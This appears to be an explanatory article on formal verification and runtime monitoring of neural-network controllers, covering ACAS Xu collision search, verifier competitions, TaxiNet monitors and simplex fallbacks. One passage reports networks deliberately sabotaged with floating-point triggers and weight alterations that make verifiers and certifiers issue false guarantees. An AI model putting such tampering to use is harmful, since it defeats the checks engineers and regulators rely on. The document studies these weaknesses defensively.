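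Many newer verifiers start by calculating bounds. The simplest kind is an interval. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so c lies between 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. The lower bound of 1 is below 1.5, so this calculation does not prove the property, even though the true minimum is 2. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, although they can never both be 1.

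The remedy is called branch and bound. The verifier splits the range of x at 0 and recalculates the bounds for each half. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so c lies between 2 and 3. The other half gives the same bounds on c, which completes the proof. If one half had still been inconclusive, the verifier would have split it again.

Linear bounds can make the cut unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and c is at least 2. The strongest verifiers now carry linear bounds through every layer and split only where the bounds are too loose.

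### A proof about one second of flight

Researchers have proved for most of the ACAS Xu networks that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. They express "directly ahead" and "moving towards" as ranges of the five inputs, and the verifier proves that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score within those ranges.

No amount of testing could provide this guarantee, but it is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single output of the network. It does not cover how the aircraft moves after the command or what the network will command a second later. A system that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy the property and still steer the aircraft more or less straight into the intruder. Proving that aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the aircraft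 as they affect each other over a whole encounter.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove closed-loop safety for the full range of speeds and directions. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation. Aviation calls this a near mid-air collision.

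Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would have to cope with noise, delay and manoeuvring intruders, but they reasoned that it should at least be safe in these easier conditions.

The researchers first made a small change to the system, called quantization. Before each run of a network, a program rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid, with initial steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network can then receive only a limited number of inputs, so the researchers can learn what it does on all of them by running it. This method does not require analysing the network's weights and works for a network of any size or design.

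They then searched backwards in time. They divided all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, by the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each group, the program carries out these steps:

1. It calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
2. It runs the networks on every grid cell that covers those earlier situations.
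3. It keeps only the cells where the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats this for the second before, and so on.

If no earlier situations remain, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path to a collision, because the system is inactive beyond that distance and any encounter could start there.

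Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks, without the grid. If the aircraft did not collide in the replay, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process must eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original system.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. They did not run the same search on the original table, so the compression may not have caused this collision.

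They found another case more worrying. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from its path. The network then commanded a turn that took the aircraft back into the path, and the two collided, even though no part had broken and the sensors were perfect. This is clearly an unintended action, since the safety system caused a collision that would not have happened without it.

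In a third case, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed through the point directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. As in the Mars Polar Lander failure, a detail of how the parts were connected disrupted an exchange between them that otherwise seemed sound.

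### Where the system was safe, and what simulation missed

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof covers every intruder speed and direction in the system's range, but it applies to the rounded system, not the original networks. It also starts at about 680 miles an hour, which is faster than airliners cruise. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.

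They also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures. They simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with perfect sensors and with speeds and directions chosen at random from the full operating range. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When their relative altitude was changing, batches averaged 0.07 collisions, so more than nine in ten batches would have contained none.

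The simulations could also have misled an engineer into thinking that only very fast intruders were dangerous. In the 150 million same-altitude encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390.

Earlier researchers had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, based on real flight patterns and noisy sensors, and found a near-collision probability of about 10⁻⁴. Unlike the backward search, this kind of test weights encounters by how often they occur. This matters because an avoidance system can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, as long as it prevents many more collisions than it causes. But the overall probability doesn't show whether the system caused some of the near-collisions, or which were due to sensor noise and which to the network's own decisions. The closed-loop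 search can show both, and it gives engineers specific encounters to fix.

### A proof about numbers the computer does not use

*Reluplex* and most other verifiers model a network as calculating with exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ is 0, because the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 is 1. The result can also depend on the precision, since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Computers that work on many sums in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

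Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks to exploit this. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above. The neuron's output depends on the computer's arithmetic, and under some kinds of arithmetic it makes the network misclassify nearly everything. One version classified 98.11 percent of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit.

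A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks, and each missed at least two of the hidden triggers. The tools' proofs could be correct for the ideal network but false for the program that runs.

These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary ones seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that calculates how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. It certifies an image if the leading answer is far enough ahead that no small change to the image should overturn it. Murray searched for false certificates among test images for three normally trained image networks and found none at the usual sizes of change. The only false certificates were for changes of about two millionths or less, which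 are far too small to matter.

Murray then altered the weights of one network by adding large constants that cancel out almost completely in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images now had false certificates. The certifier could not detect the change. So rounding is probably a minor worry for engineers who trained the network themselves, but a serious one if somebody else could have tampered with the weights.

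Engineers have some ways to close this gap. Murray's method adds a safety margin for rounding, and works for simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Szász and colleagues say that bounds can be sound if the computer always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. That should be easier to arrange on a dedicated aircraft computer than in a data centre. Bak and Tran's method runs the network itself, which avoids the problem if the test computer and the aircraft's computer do the arithmetic identically.

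Verifying the program code directly would be more thorough, but the tools are not ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, each verifier gave the right verdict on 11 percent of the pieces and a wrong one on 3 percent.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

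Verification of idealised networks has improved quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which each tool has a limited time to prove or refute a list of properties. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), ranked seven.

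The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. The contest includes 186 problems, each pairing one of the networks with one of ten properties. When researchers first attempted them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and refuted 47, so in about a quarter of the problems the network lacks the property that researchers hoped it had.

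The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how much depends on the type of network:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | The advisory is suitable throughout a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
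| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance estimators for generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | The estimate is close to the intended distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

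How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. The winner handled a photograph classifier with 138 million weights but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use more complicated functions than ReLU, which are harder to bound. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 transformer problems, but this result may be unreliable. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

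No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. The contest also included 60 problems about image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. These problems were selected to include many hard cases, and the winner solved 38.

Training for provability also reduces accuracy. One of those classifiers sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 83.5 percent of the time. The researchers could prove that its answer was both right and stable for only 66.0 percent of the photographs, when each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another version, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, was right 57.2 percent of the time and provably right and stable for 35.5 percent of the photographs. Better verifiers would raise the proved figures a little, but never above the accuracy of the network itself.

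### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. Stanley Bak, who also worked on the collision study, and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck beat tools that research groups had developed over many years, and it received no penalties for wrong answers.

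This makes verification tools less work to develop, but their answers still need checking. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers treat it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Tools written by people also need checking. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers.

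The organisers know the answers to some of the contest's problems in advance, which helps to catch such errors. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues hope to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much smaller than the verifier, and it would matter less who or what had written the verifier.

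### How far this is from driving and language

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs with physical meanings, so engineers can write "directly ahead" as a range of numbers. They cannot define a pedestrian as a range of pixel values, so for driving networks that take camera images, researchers usually prove something narrower, such as that no small change to the brightness of the pixels in one photograph will change the network's answer. Such a proof is useful against certain attacks, but it does not cover other photographs, even one of the same pedestrian at dusk.

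Some of the contest's benchmarks come closer to what a car needs. One uses a small object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still marks the same object after any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A detector for a real car would need much larger images, and the property covers only slight variations of known images.

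The road-image benchmark tries to avoid the problem of specification. Researchers trained one network to generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another to estimate the distance from the picture. They joined the two, so the input is a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. An engineer would recognise the resulting property, which is that the estimate must be close to the requested distance. But a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and does not show that these resemble what a camera would record on a road.

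Verification of language classifiers is at a similar stage. The two sentence classifiers in the contest have about 4,000 weights each. One detects when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects requests for medical advice. A much larger language model, which the verifier does not examine, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers reword a sentence several ways, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and test whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. In 662 of 1,080 cases, the tools showed that it does not. Some of those failures may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs are also limited, because a new rewording could fall outside the box.

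Large language models have billions of weights, far more than any network in the contest. Murray notes that certifiers based on how fast the output can change have scaled to models with a billion weights or more. But these certifiers only show that small changes to an input leave its classification unchanged. Nobody has a comparable formula for "gives safe medical advice", so a faster verifier would not be enough to prove that a model does this.

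### Small networks, rounded inputs and a table in reserve

Defenders of formal verification reply that many machines do not need a large network. A controller often has only a handful of inputs, and a small network is enough for steering. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a network with 275 weights includes both the controller of a simplified drone and an approximation of how the drone moves, so an ordinary verifier can check the closed loop. The property concerns stability, meaning that the drone settles back towards its intended state after a disturbance. The winner solved all 80 problems in this set, proving 68 and refuting 12, though the proofs hold for a real drone only as far as the approximation matches it.

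Engineers can also round the inputs, as Bak and Tran did. The network then behaves like a large table, and engineers can check it by running every entry that matters. Rounding usually reduces performance a little. The method depends on having few inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 52 by 52 pixels has 2²⁷⁰⁴ possible values, or about 10⁸¹⁴, so nobody could apply the method directly to a camera.

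Engineers can also keep part of the original table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores such a hybrid to compress the table while preserving safety and providing evidence that a regulator could accept. The system uses the networks where they reliably reproduce the table and the stored entries, which Pagetti calls a safety net, everywhere else. The guarantee then depends only on the engineers having correctly identified where the networks are wrong.

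The safety net, however, uses some of the memory that the networks were meant to save. In the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, the five networks differed from the table on 30 to 43 percent of the entries that specify a turn. A designer who insisted on exact agreement would have to store all of them. Boniol and colleagues also object that the combination makes the system more complex.

They propose compressing the table with a binary decision diagram instead of a network. The diagram is a kind of flow chart in which the answers to yes-or-no questions about the situation lead to an advisory. Whenever two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram merges them and stores the shared part once. Neighbouring situations usually call for the same advisory, so this saves a lot of space. One of the five tables, with nearly 90 million entries, became a diagram with 483,638 nodes.

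The diagram gives the same advisory as the table for every entry, and engineers can check a property over the whole diagram and get a precise counterexample if it fails. This considerably weakens the case for using a network in ACAS Xu. As with Rudin's readable models, there is little reason to accept a black box if something easier to check does the same job. But proving that aircraft will stay apart still requires a closed-loop analysis of the table itself, because the diagram only reproduces the table's advisories.

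Both the hybrid and the diagram also depend on a table of the right advisory for every situation, calculated beforehand. Engineers have no such table for a network that interprets camera images, so they cannot identify in advance every input it will get wrong. They have to detect problems while the system is running and switch to something safer.

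## Guarding a network that steers a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Researchers have used it to study how simpler components can monitor a network and take over before it causes harm.

### From a picture to a steering command

A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. The network uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller, with no learned parts, turns these two numbers into a steering command. The cycle repeats as the aircraft moves. The version of the network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels and has more than two million weights.

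According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Engineers cannot check this on the network alone, because they cannot define a runway in pixel values, just as they cannot define a pedestrian that way. To do so, they would have to define every image that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

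### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can still limit what a bad estimate does to the aircraft. The standard design is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article on using simplicity to control complexity. It pairs a complicated controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can. On a taxiing aircraft it could work like this:

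1. The network and its steering controller propose a command.
2. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the aircraft moves, calculates where the aircraft could be by the next check if it followed the command.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the aircraft on the taxiway from all of those positions, the aircraft follows the command.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. In this example, it simply brakes.

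This provides a guarantee only if the monitor always switches to the fallback in time to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. A situation is recoverable if braking from it keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. The aircraft starts in a recoverable situation. At each check, the monitor either confirms that the aircraft will still be in a recoverable situation at the next check or hands control to the fallback, which brakes. If the monitor is correct and the brakes work, the aircraft therefore never leaves the taxiway, however bad the network is.

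Suppose the edge of the taxiway is 8 metres from the centreline and the aircraft is p metres from the centreline, pointing outwards at an angle θ. It moves at speed v, brakes with deceleration a, and takes up to t seconds to start braking. The monitor's estimate of p may be wrong by up to e metres. If the aircraft moves in a straight line, the network may keep control only while

p + (v·t + v²/2a) · sin θ + e ≤ 8.

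The bracketed term is the distance the aircraft covers before it stops, and multiplying it by sin θ gives the sideways part of that distance. The table assumes a perfect monitor and uses made-up values of 1.5 seconds for the delay (one second until the next check and half a second for the brakes to engage) and 1 metre per second squared for the braking.

| Speed | Angle away from the centreline | Distance to stop | Sideways movement | Furthest the aircraft may be from the centreline |
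|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10° | 20 m | 3.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 20° | 20 m | 6.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 30° | 20 m | 10 m | Too late even on the centreline |
| 2.5 m/s | 20° | 6.9 m | 2.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 30° | 6.9 m | 3.4 m | 4.6 m |

Slowing down helps a lot, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A real rule would have to be stricter than this one, because the network can turn the aircraft further outwards during the second before the next check.

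The design already works in aircraft without any learned parts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. The pilot is the complicated controller, and a conventional program takes over if a collision is near. The paper calls this kind of protection the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

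Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the fallback can be an unverified controller. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

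### Monitors that use other sensors

In 2020 Collins Aerospace and its partners built a safety architecture of this kind around Boeing's taxiing platform, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. The system prefers this estimate.
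- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline in the camera image by conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it if GPS is missing or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it if neither of the others is available.

One program selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A second program predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting.

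To test the design, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly. They trained one only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In the runs Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The architecture can therefore protect the aircraft from a bad network, but Cofer gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

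The monitor only has to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, whereas the network has to keep it within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The monitor can therefore be much less accurate than the network, and its GPS may not be precise enough to replace the network. The monitor also measures the result of the steering, so it can detect drift without identifying its cause.

The monitors are not fully independent. The system uses the computer-vision estimate to correct the GPS monitor from time to time, because a sideways velocity error of only 0.1 metres per second adds up to 6 metres in a minute. The inertial monitor starts from the GPS or computer-vision estimate. If the vision program mistook a seam in the tarmac for the centreline, the error could spread to all three monitors.

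### A monitor that reads the network's own neurons

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely TaxiNet was to steer an aircraft off the taxiway. They counted a failure if the aircraft was more than 8 metres from the centreline or pointed more than 35 degrees away from it. They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three ranges. They then compared the network's estimates with the true values on 11,108 pictures.

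The network put the aircraft in the correct strip 62 percent of the time. It was most accurate in the middle strip, at 84 percent. In the leftmost strip it was correct for only 25 percent of the pictures, and for 38 percent it placed the aircraft in the middle strip. The researchers attribute this to training mainly on pictures taken near the centreline. The network confused left and right for only 8 of the 7,024 pictures taken outside the middle strip.

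They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these error rates. At each step, their model randomly picks an estimate using the rates for the aircraft's true position, the controller chooses to go left, right or straight, and the aircraft moves accordingly. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a failure. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the running time doesn't depend on the size of the network. The error rates imply that an aircraft in the middle strip pointing straight ahead has a 39 percent chance of turning unnecessarily at the next step.

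The researchers also added a monitor. They used a separate set of 5,554 pictures to learn rules linking the values of the network's neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a picture triggers one of the rules, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. The monitor accepted 82 percent of the pictures. It lowered the calculated probability of failure and cut the chance of the unnecessary turn to about 32 percent.

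The published accuracies imply that the monitor still missed most of the errors, rejecting about a quarter of the pictures for which the network chose the wrong strip. The network had chosen the right strip in nearly half of the pictures the monitor rejected. That measure is a little unfair, because the monitor checked for errors of more than 1 metre and for heading errors, but the improvement was modest either way.

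The analysis assumes that future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, and that each error is independent of the last. It also estimates the error rates from a limited number of pictures. The researchers tried to calculate how much this uncertainty could change the result, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit.

### A proof about generated pictures

Katz and colleagues aimed for a proof instead of a probability. They studied a much smaller network, which takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Stanford researchers had trained it for the same task in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

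The researchers trained a second network, the generator, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Given a position, a heading and two numbers that vary the scene, it produces a picture of the runway. As in the road-image benchmark, they joined the two networks, so a verifier had to handle only four inputs.

The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the sharpest left and right turns the network could command for any picture the generator could produce there. The researchers used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the process. The runway's edges are 10 metres from its centreline. The researchers proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second stays on the runway from almost any starting position if it starts out pointing roughly straight along it. If it starts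 within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The method could not determine whether an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards stays on the runway.

This closed-loop guarantee holds only for pictures the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on pictures from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The researchers measured how closely it could match each training picture, which shows whether it reproduces known conditions but not what would happen with snow or a new kind of marking.

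Later studies have tested the taxiing network under harder conditions. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the vision component caused the most problems near the edges of the runway, where the aircraft has the least room to recover. In *SAVER* (2024), the aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and the researchers added random noise to every pixel. The network had less than a 90 percent chance of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres.

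Researchers still use taxiing as a test problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to it. The network returns a set of possible positions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield limits the aircraft's actions based on that set. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies the small Stanford network again, using newer models of the camera's view. Cofer's team moved on to collision avoidance, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the team's flight test of a network protected by runtime monitoring.

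### When the network and its monitor fail together

A monitor that judges whether a picture is trustworthy usually has to learn this from pictures too. It can then fail on the same ones as the network. The probability that both fail is

P(network fails) · P(monitor fails | network fails),

and the second factor can be much higher than the monitor's failure rate over all pictures.

Suppose it rains heavily 5 percent of the time. In heavy rain, the network and the monitor each fail on 1 picture in 50, and otherwise on 1 in 10,000. Over all conditions, each fails on about 1 picture in 900. Most of these failures happen in the rain, so even if the two fail independently there, both fail on about 1 picture in 50,000 overall. That is about 17 times as often as an engineer would expect from multiplying the overall rates, which gives about 1 in 830,000. If the same raindrops on the lens mislead both,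 so that the monitor misses half of the network's errors in the rain, both fail on about 1 picture in 2,000. Each part's overall failure rate is the same whether or not their failures coincide, so testing the parts separately would not reveal how often both fail.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, similarly criticize safety estimates that give a learned component a single failure rate. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain by night, and keep a separate estimate for each. The separate estimates let engineers see where the component is weak and where they have too little data. They would correct the first error in the example, but not the second, which comes from a shared cause within one situation.

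The ten-rejection rule of Păsăreanu and colleagues has the same weakness. Their monitor rejects 17.9 percent of pictures, and they treat each rejection as independent, so the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart look alike. If low sun made the monitor reject 95 percent of pictures for 5 percent of the time, and it rejected fewer at other times so that the average stayed the same, the chance would be about 3 percent, nearly a million times higher. The system would then abort far more often than the calculation implies.

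Engineers can reduce the overlap by checking the network's output against information that does not come from the network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty signals. The network estimates the positions of several runway features and the uncertainty of each, and the monitor rejects estimates that do not fit the runway's known shape. This should catch one badly misplaced runway corner, but it could miss an error that moves all the corners together, such as mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the right one.

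### Rules written by hand

A simpler safeguard is the override rule, ordinary code that replaces the network's output in specified situations. Guy Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, defines such a rule by a condition on the network's inputs, a condition on its outputs and an action to take if both are met. DeepRM, a network that assigns computing jobs to machines, sometimes output an instruction to start a job that did not exist. Its developers added a rule that makes the system wait whenever this happens.

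The rule reliably prevents that mistake, because a program can check whether a job exists. A rule such as "brake if the picture shows a person" would need another network to apply it. Each rule also covers only a problem developers have anticipated, so they keep adding rules as they discover new failures. Guy Katz warns that it can become unclear how the rules interact and which one takes precedence.

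The proposed remedy is to write each rule as a separate scenario that can block certain outputs. The system then takes the network's highest-scoring output that no rule blocks. If the rules block every output, the system stops responding. For example, one rule might forbid turning left towards a parked lorry, another turning right near the edge, a third going straight towards an obstacle and a fourth stopping on an active runway. Each rule is sensible, but together they could leave the aircraft with no permitted action. Engineers can use existing tools to look for such conflicts.

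### The price of stopping too often

Safer monitors tend to intervene more, and every false alarm reduces availability. Suppose a monitor checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 1 check in 10,000. Ten minutes of taxiing involves 600 checks, so if the alarms are independent, about one aircraft in 17 will stop unnecessarily. If fog causes the alarms, many aircraft may stop on the same morning. Stopping on a runway can be dangerous, and Cofer's team used the order to slow down partly to avoid stopping there.

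In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary stops in driverless cars. They start from an earlier design in which a conventional program detects obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner, and brakes if the learned driving system misses one. The program always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, it would always detect an obstacle half a metre high at 40 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 20 metres per second, ignoring any delay, so its speed limit would be 20 metres per second.

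The earlier program did not know where the lanes were, so it also braked for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex lets the trusted and learned parts exchange information in both directions:

- The trusted program tells the learned planner about an obstacle it has missed and asks for a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check, and brakes otherwise.
- The learned system tells the trusted program where the lanes are. The program brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

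The researchers tested this in simulation by making the learned system miss obstacles. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the car with only the learned system crashed in all ten runs, while the cars with a trusted program stopped every time. With an obstacle in the next lane, the earlier design finished the route in one run out of ten and the new one in seven, with no collisions. The researchers tested replanning in a different simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both exchanges together in one car.

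Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design is as safe as the old one if obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. The proof assumes that the sensors work, the car keeps to its speed limit, and obstacles are either stationary or moving away. It also assumes that lane detection is correct. They compare this with assuming that the brakes work, since a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway.

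Engineers can test a brake against a specification but cannot do this for a learned lane detector, which weakens the comparison. Lane and obstacle detection also come from the same learned system and use the same sensors, so one patch of glare might affect both. Bansal and colleagues call them independent because neither uses the other's output.

The paper's formulas show how much protection the new design could lose, compared with the earlier one, when both functions fail. Suppose the lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, an unguarded missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and the lane error misleads the trusted program with probability 0.5. The probability of an accident is then 0.10 in the earlier design, about 0.51 in the new one and 0.91 with no trusted program. These inputs are made up, but the order is always the same unless some of the probabilities are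 equal. In return, the new design makes fewer unnecessary stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

### A monitor that knows every error

An engineer who has a complete list of the network's errors doesn't need a learned monitor. Safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance apply this idea by storing the right answer for every input the network gets wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built them for two simplified systems, one for turn instructions and one for climb and descend instructions.

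The researchers ran the networks on every entry in the original tables and stored the entries the networks got wrong. The networks for turning were right for 99.65 percent of entries on average, and the whole system took up 4.76 megabytes. Those for climbing and descending were right for 97.77 percent, but that system took up about 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for stored corrections. The combined system agrees with the table on every entry even if the network is less accurate, because the additional errors are added to the list of corrections.

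That guarantee does not require failures to be independent or new situations to resemble old ones. But like the earlier hybrid, it requires a complete table of right answers, which nobody could compile for TaxiNet. It also covers only the situations on the table's grid. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point, and nobody has proved that the answer for that point is right for the situations in between. The turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of conditions could be about ten thousand times as large, so a safety net for practical use would be much bigger than theirs.

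### When stopping is not safe

Every version of the simplex architecture needs a fallback that works from the current situation. A taxiing aircraft can usually fall back on stopping, but an aircraft in the air cannot. Cofer lists deciding whether to abandon a landing or a take-off among the further problems for the programme. An aircraft at 70 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 820 metres to stop. If the monitor first detects a problem with 600 metres of runway left, the aircraft cannot stop before the runway ends, so the fallback has to be able to fly it.

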